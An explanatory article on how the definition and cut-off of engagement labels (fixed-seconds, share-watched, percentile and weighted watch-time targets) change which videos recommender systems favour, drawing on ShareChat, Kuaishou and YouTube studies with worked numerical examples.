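# How the definition and cut-off of an engagement target change what recommender systems favour

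## How a recommender turns behaviour into a yes-or-no target

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person from a catalogue too large to browse. Video apps, social networks, music services and online bookshops use such systems. Most learn from records of past behaviour by finding patterns in what many people watched, played or bought, and using those patterns to estimate how one person will respond to an item he or she has not seen.

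An engagement label is the recorded outcome that a recommender learns to predict for one user and one item. It determines which outcomes the system treats as good. A continuous label can take any value on a scale, such as the number of seconds watched. A binary label is either 1 for success or 0 for failure. To make a binary label from a continuous measure, an engineer picks a cut-off (also called a threshold), the value at which the label changes from 0 to 1. For example, "watched at least 20 seconds" is a binary label with a cut-off of 20 seconds. Two teams could start from the same viewing log, choose different cut-offs, and end up with systems that rank the same videos in different orders.

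### From the log to the feed

A recommender starts with a record of what a user did. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) drew on their work on a television show recommender to distinguish explicit feedback, such as star ratings, from implicit feedback, such as purchases, viewing, searches and mouse movements, from which the system has to infer a preference. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. Someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. A television may be on while its owner sleeps, and a shopper may buy a book as a gift.

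Short-video apps depend on implicit feedback more than most services do. As Quan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain, apps such as TikTok play each video automatically, so there is no click to show that the user wanted it. The main signal left is how long the user stayed, because likes and shares are rare. In *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra (2023) analysed a week of data from a short-video app with 200 million users and found about 1,090 likes, 310 shares and 4 comments for every 10,000 successful plays.

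An engineer then writes a rule that labels each row of the log as positive or negative. The cut-off can be a fixed number of seconds or a share of the video. Saket and colleagues use one of each as baselines, counting a play as positive if the user watches more than 20 seconds in one and more than half the video in the other. The cut-off can also be calculated from the data. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) describes training data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video app. In one version of that data, a play is positive if its watch time exceeds the 60th percentile, the value that 60% of all plays fall below.

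Next, a model learns to predict the label from facts about the user, the item and the moment. For each past play, it outputs a probability p that the label is 1. The usual training penalty is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. If 51 out of 100 similar plays were labelled 1, an output of 0.51 minimises the penalty. The output can therefore serve as an estimate of how likely this user is to cross the cut-off on this item.

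One prediction seldom decides the order alone. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, lay out the stages of a large video recommender. One component picks a short list of candidates from the whole catalogue, and a model predicts several behaviours for each candidate. The system merges these predictions into a single ranking score, sorts by it, and then applies further rules, for example to keep the list varied. Most systems in use, including those of Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, do the merging with a formula whose form engineers choose by hand. A simple one is the weighted sum

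score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is a predicted behaviour and each w is the importance that the company gives it.

Published descriptions of particular apps fit this outline. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025), a light model selects about 1,000 videos for a user, and the system then scores and sorts the top 200. The predictions behind the score include whether the user will share, comment on or hide the video. They also include watch time in both a binary form (whether the user will watch for more than 30 seconds) and a continuous one (how long the user will watch). Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, multiplies the predicted probability of an action by a weight for the value of that action, according to Pandaily's *China's Next Wave* (2025). *What Makes TikTok Tick* (2021) reproduces an older TikTok formula, which the New York Times published in simplified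 form. That formula adds together weighted terms for the probability of a like, a comment and a play, and for expected playing time.

### Why engineers use a cut-off

One reason to reduce an exact watch time to a yes or a no is that very long plays can otherwise dominate training. Most watch times at Kuaishou are below 120 seconds, but Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2023) note in *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* that some exceed an hour, because a video was played repeatedly or belonged to an unusual genre. If a model predicts 30 seconds for an hour-long play, and the penalty is the square of the error, as in ordinary regression, that play adds as much to the total penalty as about 127,000 plays with an error of 10 seconds each. With a 20-second cut-off, the hour-long play becomes a 1 and has no more weight in training than any other 1.

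The yes-or-no problem is also easier to learn. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, make this point about methods that replace one regression with a series of classifications, in *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network*. Small differences in watch time are mostly noise. Leaving after 43 seconds rather than 41 indicates little about interest, and a cut-off that doesn't fall between the two gives both views the same label.

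A cut-off can also make watch time easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues argue that finishing a video shows a fairly strong preference, which a raw count of seconds does not bring out. TikTok similarly described watching a longer video from beginning to end as a strong indicator of interest in 2020, as quoted in Tubefilter's *In A First, TikTok Lifts Veil On Inner-Workings Of #ForYou Page Algorithm*.

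Yes-or-no targets are also easier to combine in a ranking score. The probabilities of a like, a share and a 20-second watch all lie between 0 and 1, so a weight can express how many likes the company thinks a share is worth. Predicted seconds can be added to the same score, as Facebook's and TikTok's formulas suggest, but their weight must also convert seconds to the scale of the other terms, and a few very large predictions can outweigh those terms.

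### What a cut-off discards

The cut-off gives all values on the same side of it the same label. If it is set at 20 seconds, a play of 21 seconds and a play of 21 minutes are both labelled 1, while a viewer who swiped away at once and one who left after 19 seconds are both labelled 0. A model that learns only from this label cannot distinguish between plays labelled the same way.

Engineers can keep some of the information that a yes-or-no label discards. Hu and colleagues reduce viewing logs to such labels but use the amount watched as a weight. They define r as the number of times a user watched a show in full, so r = 0.7 means 70% of it and r = 2 means two complete viewings. The label is 1 whenever r is above zero, although they add that a designer could set a minimum instead. They then weight each label in training by a confidence of 1 + αr, and α = 40 worked well in their experiments.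 A show that the user never watched gets a confidence of 1, one watched to 70% gets 29, and one watched twice gets 81. The two watched shows have the same label, but a mistake about the one watched twice adds far more to the training loss.

Another remedy is to use many cut-offs at once. *FlowTime* (2026) sets out the relation on which such methods rest. If c₁, c₂ and so on are cut-offs in rising order and c₀ is zero, expected watch time is approximately

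P(y > c₁)(c₁ − c₀) + P(y > c₂)(c₂ − c₁) + …,

that is, the chance of passing each cut-off times the gap below it, added up. A single binary label is one term of this sum. With more and finer cut-offs the sum approaches the mean. It does not reproduce the log exactly, and *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) objects that methods of this kind still lose part of the fine structure of watch time and depend on where the designer puts the divisions.

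A mean also loses information, so the case for continuous labels is weaker than it may look. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two videos can have the same length and the same expected watch time although their audiences behave quite differently. For example, everybody might watch 25 seconds of one 60-second video, while half the viewers of another leave at once and the rest watch 50 seconds. Both videos have a mean of 25 seconds, so the mean cannot separate them, and two plausible cut-offs rank them in opposite orders. The label "at least 20 seconds" gives the first video 100% success and the second 50%, while "at least half watched" gives them 0% and 50%.

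Neither kind of label records why someone stayed. For *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 people about clicks and viewings they had not really wanted. They call it "tolerance" when a person continues with an item after losing interest. They also ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a system, on a video platform with millions of users. Changing only the labels, so that tolerated viewings no longer counted as plain successes, produced a small gain of up to 0.67% in the share of users who came back the next day.

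### Three videos and one habit of leaving

A simple model can isolate the effect of the label. In this model, viewers leave every video at the same constant rate, whatever its subject or length, and nobody replays anything. The chance that a viewer is still watching after t seconds is exp(−t/30) until the video ends. If videos never ended, viewers would stay for 30 seconds on average. The model includes three videos, which last 15, 60 and 300 seconds.

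The label "at least half watched" requires the viewer to reach 7.5 seconds in a 15-second video, 30 seconds in a 60-second video and 150 seconds in a 300-second video. The chances are exp(−0.25), exp(−1) and exp(−5), or about 78%, 37% and 0.7%. For the label "at least 20 seconds", the chance is exp(−20/30), or 51%, in any video at least that long, and zero in the 15-second video. Mean watch time in a video of length L seconds is 30 × (1 − exp(−L/30)) seconds.

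| Length of video | At least half watched | At least 20 seconds | Mean watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 78% | 0% | 11.8 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 37% | 51% | 25.9 seconds |
| 300 seconds | 0.7% | 51% | 30.0 seconds |

Viewers have the same tendency to leave in all three rows, but each target ranks the videos differently. "At least half watched" is a share-watched label, whose cut-off is a set share of the item's length. It ranks the shortest video first and the longest last. "At least 20 seconds" is a fixed-seconds label, which has the same cut-off for every item. It excludes the 15-second video and ranks the other two equally. Mean watch time ranks the videos from longest to shortest.

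The two cut-offs are the same for a 40-second video, since half its length is 20 seconds, and 51% of plays reach that point. For shorter videos, the share-watched label is easier to satisfy. In a 30-second video, 61% of viewers get halfway and 51% reach 20 seconds. For longer videos, the fixed-seconds label is easier to satisfy, and the gap widens as length increases.

Combining predictions can produce yet another order. Suppose an app scores each video by adding the probability that a user watches at least half of it to 0.05 times the expected number of seconds watched. The 15-second video scores 1.37, the 60-second video 1.66 and the 300-second video 1.51. The 60-second video now ranks first, although it ranks first on neither prediction alone. If the app lowers the weight on seconds to 0.02, the 15-second video leads again.

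The example assumes that viewers leave at a constant rate, which makes it easy to check, but real viewers do not, so its percentages are not forecasts for any platform. Zhao and colleagues use the same exponential curve only for the large group of viewers who skip a video almost at once. The other viewers' watch times form separate peaks. On Xiaohongshu, viewers of a cooking video tended either to leave early or to finish it, a beauty video also drew many replays, and viewers of a film compilation left at the breaks between scenes. *SWaT* (2024) therefore models the chance of continuing separately for each stretch of a video and counts automatic replays. When many viewers leave at about the same point, moving the cut-off from just before that point to just after it can greatly change the success rate.

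### Duration bias

The differences in the table are examples of duration bias, the part of a watch-based measure that comes from the item's length rather than the user's interest. In Zhang and colleagues' causal diagram, watch time depends on how well the video matches the user and, separately, on how long the video is. A model that learns from watch time alone mixes the two effects.

*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) traces the bias to truncation. Each viewer would watch a video for some length of time if it were long enough, but the end of the video can cut this short. In the example, viewers would watch each video for an average of 30 seconds, but the 15-second video ends before many of them are ready to leave, so its average logged watch time is only 11.8 seconds.

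Video length has a larger effect in platform data than in the example. Quan and colleagues found that average viewing time rose almost in a straight line with video length on both Kuaishou and WeChat Channels, the Chinese messaging app's video service, whereas in the example it levels off at 30 seconds. Viewers of longer videos on these platforms must therefore leave more slowly or replay more, so a target based on watch time would favour long videos by a wider margin than in the table. Training can add to this bias. The models in *DVR* (2022) predicted too much watch time for long videos and too little for short ones, and they recommended almost no short videos.

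*Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) tested dividing watch time by video length on public data from Kuaishou and concluded that this cannot remove duration bias. The example suggests that division turns an advantage for long videos into one for short videos, since the average share watched is 79% for the 15-second video, 43% for the 60-second video and 10% for the 300-second video. As Liu and colleagues observe, someone who watches for 10 seconds nearly finishes a 12-second video but leaves a 60-second one early, which does not mean they liked the shorter video more. Length-relative labels are a more direct attempt to correct the bias, as they compare a viewing with other viewings of items of similar length.

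Whether this effect is a bias depends on what the platform wants to measure. If the goal is total minutes watched, the extra seconds that a long video collects count towards it. Quan and colleagues reject this view. They found that the last video people watched before closing WeChat Channels tended to be longer than the others, and they take this as a sign that long videos tire users. The finding is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it, since people may also run out of time during a long video.

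### What a cut-off rewards a creator for

When a creator changes a video to raise its ranking, how much the change helps depends on the target. If S(t) is the share of viewers still watching after t seconds, a binary label with a cut-off at c seconds gives the video a success rate of S(c), the height of the S(t) curve at c. Mean watch time is the area under the whole curve.

Under a binary label, an edit to a video raises its measured engagement only if it moves viewers past the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 20 seconds and the video lasts five minutes. Keeping a viewer for 15 seconds instead of 5 leaves the label at 0, and keeping a viewer for 200 seconds instead of 25 leaves it at 1. Keeping a viewer for 21 seconds instead of 19 changes the label from 0 to 1. Under mean watch time, every added second counts equally, so these three changes would be gains of 10, 175 and 2 seconds.

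The choice of target also affects which parts of a video are worth improving. If a better opening to the 60-second video halves the rate at which viewers leave during the first 10 seconds, the share who reach 20 seconds rises from 51% to 61%, and mean watch time rises from 25.9 to 29.8 seconds. If the creator makes the same improvement between seconds 30 and 40 instead, mean watch time rises to 26.9 seconds, but the share who reach 20 seconds stays at 51%. Both targets reward a strong opening because most of the audience is still there to see it, but only mean watch time rewards improvements after the 20-second cut-off.

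Creators can also change the length, without making the video any more or less interesting:

- Under "at least half watched", shorter is always better. A creator who cuts a video from 60 seconds to 15 raises its success rate from 37% to 78%.
- Under "at least 20 seconds", a video has to last 20 seconds to succeed at all, and further length adds nothing.
- Under mean watch time, longer is always better, but the gain shrinks. Going from 15 to 60 seconds adds 14.1 seconds of watching, and going from 60 to 300 adds only 4.1.

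Creators do not necessarily act on these incentives. A creator usually cannot see the label, and an edit affects the ranking only after the model has learned from new plays or detected a feature of the video associated with success. Other predictions in the ranking score also weaken the incentives. A good ending may bring in likes and shares even if it comes long after the cut-off, and on Facebook it may raise the separate prediction of how long people will watch.

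### Labels, counters and payment rules

Platforms also use cut-offs for purposes other than training a recommender. One cut-off determines when a play becomes a counted view, which adds to the number shown under a video. A payment cut-off sets how much consumption is needed before a creator starts to earn, though some payment cut-offs are based on the item's length instead.

The three rules can differ within a single app. An app could add a play to its public counter after 3 seconds, label it a success in the recommender's training data after 20 seconds, and pay the creator for it after 30 seconds. If 1,000 people started the 60-second video from the earlier example, the counter would show 905 views, the training data would contain 513 successes, and the app would pay the creator for 368 plays.

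Each rule affects the creator differently. The training label changes how many people see the creator's next video, through a model whose workings the creator can only guess at. The counter changes the view count that audiences and advertisers see, and affects the ranking only if the platform feeds that count into its recommender. A payment rule directly affects income and usually appears in a contract or a help page, so a creator can plan around it to the second. A platform can change one of the three rules without changing the others, so a new definition of a view is not in itself evidence that the recommender has begun to favour different videos.

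## ShareChat's comparison of a 20-second rule with a half-the-video rule

Saket and colleagues at ShareChat, an Indian company that runs a short-video app, presented an early direct test of these two cut-offs at a workshop of the 2023 RecSys conference. They compared "watched more than 20 seconds" (WT20) with "watched more than half the video" (p50) and five other labels.

ShareChat's week of data covers a random sample of 41,316,850 users and 14,549,333 Hindi videos. Skips were the most common signal, at about 140 for every 100 successful plays. ShareChat trained the models on seven days of logs and tested them on one day not used in training.

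The model is a field-aware factorization machine, which gives each user and each video a list of 32 numbers and adjusts the lists so that a user's closely matches a video's where the label was high. The system then recommends the videos whose lists are closest to the user's. The training data contained only a user identifier, a video identifier and the label. The model therefore had no direct information about a video's length or subject, and could learn a preference for short videos or for news only from the labels.

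### The seven labels

Four of the labels are binary. The table shows how much of a 20-second video and a 300-second video a user must watch for the view to count as a success under each one.

| Label | A play succeeds if watch time exceeds | 20-second video | 300-second video |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT20 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| p50 | half the length | 10 seconds | 150 seconds |
| L1PD | log(1 + length in seconds) | 3.0 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
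| SVP | a value calculated from past plays of videos in the same length bucket | varies | varies |

The values for L1PD assume a natural logarithm, since the paper does not give the base. On that assumption, the cut-off in seconds changes little with video length, from about 3 seconds for a 20-second video (15%) to about 6 seconds for a 300-second one (2%). *Crafting Tomorrow* (2024), which also uses ShareChat data, counts a play of under 3 seconds as a skip, so L1PD comes close to a "did not skip" label. In the three-video example, L1PD would give success rates of 91%, 87% and 83% from the shortest video to the longest, a much smaller gap than under p50.

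SVP sorts videos into five length buckets, from "5 to 19 seconds" to "over 64 seconds". Within a bucket the cut-off is

(length − min) × mean ÷ max,

where min, mean and max describe past watch times in that bucket. In a feed that plays videos automatically the minimum will be close to zero, which makes the cut-off a roughly constant share of the video's length within each bucket. Suppose that people watch videos of 20 to 34 seconds for 12 seconds on average and that the longest play on record lasted 60 seconds. The share is then 12/60, or 20%, and a 30-second video needs 6 seconds. If one user leaves a video looping for ten minutes, the maximum rises to 600 seconds and the cut-off drops to 0.6 seconds. The formula is fragile for this reason, unless ShareChat removed such plays first. The printed buckets also have gaps between them. A 19-second video falls into none and would always get a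 0, though this may be only a slip in the notation.

The other three labels are continuous:

- RLTW is √log(1 + watch time).
- RLPW is √log(1 + watch percentile). The percentile comes from comparing a play with other plays of videos of the same length, to the nearest second, which makes RLPW a length-relative label.
- RLTPW is √log(1 + watch time × watch percentile).

The square root and the logarithm heavily compress long plays. RLTW is 0 for a zero-second play, 0.83 for one second, 1.55 for 10 seconds and 2.15 for 100 seconds. The first second adds more to the label than the 90 seconds between 10 and 100, so although RLTW is continuous, it depends largely on whether the user stayed at all.

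RLTPW only partly corrects for video length. If one user watches a short video for 10 seconds and another watches a long video for 60, and both watch times are at the 50th percentile for their video's length, RLPW gives the two plays the same value. RLTPW gives them 2.49 and 2.83 (with percentiles from 0 to 100), because it still counts the extra seconds.

### Success rates and return visits

The two labels favour different video lengths even before any model is trained on them. When Saket and colleagues plotted the success rate against video length, short videos had a considerable advantage under p50 and longer videos had one under WT20, as the three-video example would suggest.

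They next checked how each user's labels correlated with retention (whether the user came back to the app one, three and seven days later). Labels built on percentiles and square roots correlated with retention more strongly than SVP or the simple cut-offs did. Of the labels' components, the percentile mattered most, then watch time, then length. They could not explain why the logarithm and the square root helped.

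The correlations were small, at about 0.09 for one day and 0.12 for seven, and the larger one accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in who returned. They may also reflect differences between people, since someone with a firm habit of using the app will probably watch for longer and return more often, whatever the app recommends. The authors warn that they measured correlation and not causation, so these figures cannot show that training on a percentile label would bring more users back.

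### Predicting likes, shares and skips

Saket and colleagues next tested whether a model trained on a watch label could identify videos that users went on to like, share or save as favourites. They used two measures. One is AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen liked video than to a randomly chosen one without a like. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For skips, a low AUC is good because a useful model scores skipped videos below the others.

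| Training label | Likes | Shares | Favourites | Clicks | Skips (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1PD | 0.5853 | 0.6063 | 0.5933 | 0.5793 | 0.2504 |
| RLTPW | 0.5803 | 0.5970 | 0.5749 | 0.5788 | 0.2549 |
| RLTW | 0.5778 | 0.5897 | 0.5694 | 0.5682 | 0.2618 |
| RLPW | 0.5745 | 0.5909 | 0.5716 | 0.5825 | 0.2701 |
| WPER | 0.5703 | 0.5866 | 0.5698 | 0.5516 | 0.2605 |
| SVP | 0.5487 | 0.5517 | 0.5286 | 0.5451 | 0.2949 |

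The paper does not define WPER, which is presumably the percentage of the video watched. All six models were much better at ranking skipped videos low than at ranking liked videos high. With L1PD, the model correctly ordered about 75% of pairs containing one skipped and one unskipped video, and about 59% of pairs containing one liked and one unliked video.

The second measure, recall, is the share of videos users liked on the test day that the model had included in its recommendations. Recall rises with the number of recommendations, which the authors do not state, so only the differences between labels are informative. Recall of skips is the share of skipped videos that the model would have recommended, and again, lower is better.

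| Training label | Likes | Shares | Favourites | Clicks | Skips (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLTPW | 0.4125 | 0.5557 | 0.5112 | 0.5536 | 0.3702 |
| RLTW | 0.4102 | 0.5506 | 0.5061 | 0.5501 | 0.3726 |
| RLPW | 0.4097 | 0.5535 | 0.5112 | 0.5573 | 0.3767 |
| L1PD | 0.4050 | 0.5487 | 0.5096 | 0.5478 | 0.3674 |
| p50 | 0.3937 | 0.5293 | 0.4887 | 0.5306 | 0.3764 |
| SVP | 0.3825 | 0.5057 | 0.4590 | 0.5230 | 0.3874 |

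Neither table includes the 20-second rule (WT20), and the AUC table also leaves out the half-the-video rule (p50). The study therefore compares which plays the two rules count as successes, but not how well recommenders trained on them predict what users like.

The recall figures support the authors' preference for RLTPW over p50. The RLTPW model found about 412 of every 1,000 liked videos, and the p50 model found about 394. This gain would be worth a significant amount of money to a large app if it carried over to live use. However, the authors give no margins of error, and a single test day cannot show how much the ranking of labels varies from day to day.

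Adjusting for length did not always help in the same table. SVP, a binary label with a separate cut-off for each length bucket, did worse than plain p50 in every column, with a recall of likes of 0.3825 against 0.3937. Its formula may explain this. If very long plays pushed the cut-offs below 3 seconds, SVP would have counted some skips as successes, which would fit its poor results on skips. The authors call it "the previous SVP signal", which suggests that ShareChat already used it.

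L1PD complicates the case for continuous labels. Like p50, it is a yes-or-no label, and only the cut-off differs, yet it beat p50 in all five columns of the recall table. Its gain over p50 was 60% of RLTPW's on likes, 73% on shares and 93% on favourites. Moving the cut-off to a few seconds could therefore achieve much of the improvement over p50 while keeping a binary label.

One likely reason L1PD predicts likes well is that a user who swipes away within 3 seconds has hardly any time to press a like or share button. By separating these skips from all other plays, the label also separates plays with little chance of a like from the rest. That does not make it a good measure of satisfaction, since it treats a user who leaves a five-minute video after 6 seconds the same as one who finishes it.

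### Which lengths the models recommended

A label can favour long videos in the training data without making the trained model recommend more of them, so Saket and colleagues also examined the recommendations. Their account of the results is inconsistent. When they analyse the labels, they find that WT20 favours longer videos. When they analyse the recommended content, they write that both the threshold-based and percentage-based labels favour shorter videos. The threshold-based label is presumably WT20, which they call the "fixed threshold" label elsewhere. Yet they conclude that simple labels promote either very short or very long videos.

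The sentence may be a mistake. It may also refer to L1PD or SVP, whose cut-offs are thresholds too, in which case there is no conflict. Or the models may have behaved differently from the labels. Most videos in the sample were short, so a model that selects the closest matches to each user could pick many short videos even if a smaller share of their plays counted as successes.

Data from another app fit the label analysis better. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* charts Kuaishou's feed over 11 months in which the company aimed to raise watch time. During that period, the app showed long videos increasingly often relative to short ones. The chart is only indirect evidence about a fixed-seconds label, because total watch time increases with every extra second, whereas WT20 doesn't change after 20 seconds. The p50 labels and the resulting recommendations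 both favour short videos, but it is unclear which lengths gain once a model has learned from WT20.

### News and politics

When subjects differ in typical video length, a model that favours some lengths also favours some subjects. On ShareChat, Politics and News had longer videos than other categories. Saket and colleagues found that a model trained on RLTPW recommended more videos from both categories than a model trained on p50. Neither model had a rule about news or information identifying which videos were news.

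In the three-video example, p50 requires someone to watch a long news video for longer than a short comedy clip before the view counts as a success, so the model can learn that people like news less. The authors add that this effect can reinforce itself, because the model is then trained on data from the videos it recommends. ShareChat's model updated after every interaction, so such a loop could begin quickly.

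They take the shift as a sign that RLTPW is less biased by length. The shift shows that p50 recommended less news and politics than RLTPW, but not which amount is right. RLTPW includes raw watch time, and its formula gives a typical play of a long video a higher value than a typical play of a short one, so some of the gain for Politics and News may be a new advantage for long videos and not just the removal of an old disadvantage. RLPW, which leaves out raw watch time, would have been a better comparison. Length may also not fully explain the shift, since news viewers may stop watching at different points from comedy viewers. Comparing short news videos with long ones would help to separate the effects of length and topic.

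An average shift can also hide opposite changes for different users. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users of an Indian video platform, which the paper gives a pseudonym. Views of toxic political posts fell by 27% on average and by 49% among users who had previously seen the most of them, while users who had seen the fewest went from about 10 such posts a month to 13. The experiment removed personalised ranking altogether and did not test any watch label, but it suggests that changing the label could bring more political videos to some people and fewer to others, which a chart of category totals would not reveal.

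### The missing online test

All of these results come from logs. An offline test can check whether a model would have picked videos that users liked, but users could like only what the existing system had shown them. The test can't count a good video that WT20 would have promoted if the old system never showed it. Saket and colleagues therefore call for a test with live users.

ShareChat's researchers published online experiments the following year, but on other parts of the system. In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) kept a model that predicts nine kinds of behaviour, including views, likes and shares, and changed the weights that combine the predictions into a ranking score. The new weights improved their target measure in a two-week A/B test with 6.4 million users, and time spent and retention also rose in a second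 test on another short-video platform. Since the weights alone can change how much people use an app, the effect of replacing WT20 with p50 would depend on how much weight the view prediction carries.

An online comparison of the two labels could also be hard to judge. In *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) describe experiments at ShareChat that led to fewer but longer sessions, or to more views but fewer likes and shares. Switching between a label that favours short videos and one that favours long videos could easily have such mixed effects. To decide in these cases, Jeunen and colleagues rely on the number of daily users, the number who like or otherwise engage with something, and the time spent. In their past experiments, none of these measures had moved in the opposite direction to the company's long-term goal.

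ShareChat's definition of success also varied. *Crafting Tomorrow* defines a successful play as one that exceeds 98% of the video's length. The researchers used this definition to measure user satisfaction, but the app's recommender may not have trained on it. This measure would penalise long videos even more than p50 does.

Zhang and colleagues tested percentile-based labels on live users at Kuaishou, and both watch time and app use rose. They compared these labels with other correction methods, but not with a plain 20-second or half-the-video rule. A newer kind of model would make that comparison easier. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction*, from the Russian social media company VK, describes a system that predicts the full range of likely watch times for each user and video. An engineer can use one such prediction to calculate both the chance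 that the user passes 20 seconds and the chance that they pass the halfway point, and could then rank one group's feed by the first and another group's by the second without training two models.

Even a successful A/B test would not show how creators respond to the new label, and Saket and colleagues leave creators' motivation and output to later work. Every video in their sample already existed when they changed the label. An ordinary A/B test applies the new label to only a small share of each creator's audience, so creators have little reason to change their videos. Kalra makes this point about the random-feed experiment, which covered 1% of the platform's users and so left creators' incentives unchanged. To find out whether a half-the-video rule leads people to make shorter videos, a platform would have to apply it to most of the audience for some creators but not for others.

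## YouTube's move from views to watch time, and its 2026 rule for counting a view

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to produce views. Such a target works like a binary label with its cut-off at the click or a few seconds after it. In 2012 YouTube changed the target for its whole audience at once, whereas an A/B test of a label changes it for only some users.

YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) explained the company's reasons for the change. The old system rewarded videos that attracted clicks, for example with revealing thumbnails, whether or not people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommender, later gave an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a thumbnail that appears to offer footage and finds a person in a bedroom talking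 about the match. The next suggestion is another fan talking. If the viewer finds the footage on the fifth try, a system designed to maximise views has recorded five successes, but it would have recorded only one if the footage had come first.

YouTube switched its Suggested Videos to watch time in March 2012 and began to do the same for search in October, as it announced in *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* (2012). The new target for suggestions included the time people spent on the videos they watched next. Suppose viewers watch four minutes of one video and then leave the site, but watch two minutes of another that leads them to watch two three-minute videos. The first video has more watch time of its own, but the second contributes to eight minutes of viewing.

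For this reason, YouTube advised creators against changing the length of their videos to suit the recommendation system. Some had made videos shorter to raise the share that people watched, and others had made them longer to gain more watch time. YouTube said that shortening videos would not help and that longer videos are harder to keep interesting.

The early results are hard to reconcile. Goodrow recalls that views immediately fell 20% when watch time entered the recommendations, while YouTube reported in 2012 that total viewing time rose at once. Both can be true only if the average view became more than 25% longer. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average view became 17% longer, rising from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 later that year, and that total time fell. With a 20% drop in views, that increase would cut total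 time by about 7%. However, the figures may cover different periods, and Softpedia dates the decline in views to January, before the change to Suggested Videos.

Over the following years, YouTube's watch time grew 50% a year, according to company figures in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much the new target contributed to this growth.

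### Predicting seconds with a model of clicks

Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described how YouTube's ranking model predicted watch time. They adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, as the last stage of a neural network:

1. Each training example is an impression, meaning one occasion on which a user sees a video's thumbnail. The label is 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not.
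2. Each clicked impression gets a weight equal to the number of seconds the user then watched. Each unclicked impression gets a weight of 1.
3. The model calculates a score x for each impression and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training adjusts the model to reduce the weighted penalty for wrong predictions.
4. To rank videos, YouTube uses eˣ and not p. In logistic regression, eˣ equals the odds, p/(1 − p).

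These odds are close to the expected watch time per impression. Take N impressions that look the same to the model, of which k led to clicks and a total of S seconds of viewing. The weighted penalty is

−S log p − (N − k) log(1 − p).

It is lowest where S/p = (N − k)/(1 − p), which gives

odds = S/(N − k) = (S/N) ÷ (1 − k/N).

Here S/N is the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero seconds, and k/N is the click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* puts YouTube's click-through rate at around 1%. At that rate, the odds overstate expected watch time by only about 1%.

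For a numerical case, compare a video with an accurate thumbnail and one with a misleading thumbnail.

| | Accurate thumbnail | Misleading thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 20 | 50 |
| Average seconds watched after a click | 120 | 20 |
| Total seconds watched | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Odds from the weighted model | 2,400/980 = 2.45 | 1,000/950 = 1.05 |
| True average seconds per impression | 2.40 | 1.00 |

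A model of clicks alone would rank the video with the misleading thumbnail first, at 5% against 2% for the accurate one. The weighted model ranks the accurate one first by a wide margin. Its p for the accurate video is 2,400/3,380, or 71%, but this is no longer the probability of a click, and only the odds have a useful interpretation.

The approximation fails when clicks are common. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* tested it on 100,000 simulated impressions. With a click-through rate of 0.1%, the model estimated 0.0582 seconds per impression, almost exactly the true value. With a rate of 50%, it estimated 12.6 seconds, twice the true value of 6.3, because the formula divides by 1 − 0.5.

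This error also favours videos with high click-through rates. Suppose two videos both average 2.4 seconds of watch time per impression. The first has a 2% click-through rate and 120 seconds per click, and the second has a 10% rate and 24 seconds per click. Their odds are 2.45 and 2.67, so the second ranks higher when the two should tie. Engineers could remove the error by entering every clicked impression a second time as an unclicked one with a weight of 1, which would make the odds exactly S/N.

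The label in YouTube's method is still binary, with its cut-off at the click, but the weights restore much of the information about viewing time that the label leaves out. A click followed by one second of viewing has the same weight as no click, while a click followed by ten minutes has 600 times as much. Hu and colleagues had earlier used confidence weights in a similar way for television.

Apps that play videos automatically can't copy the method directly, because they have no clicks to use as labels, as Zhao and colleagues note about their own system. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* mentions an adaptation that brings back a cut-off in seconds by treating a play as positive if its watch time exceeds a threshold that few plays reach.

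### Which videos gain from watch time

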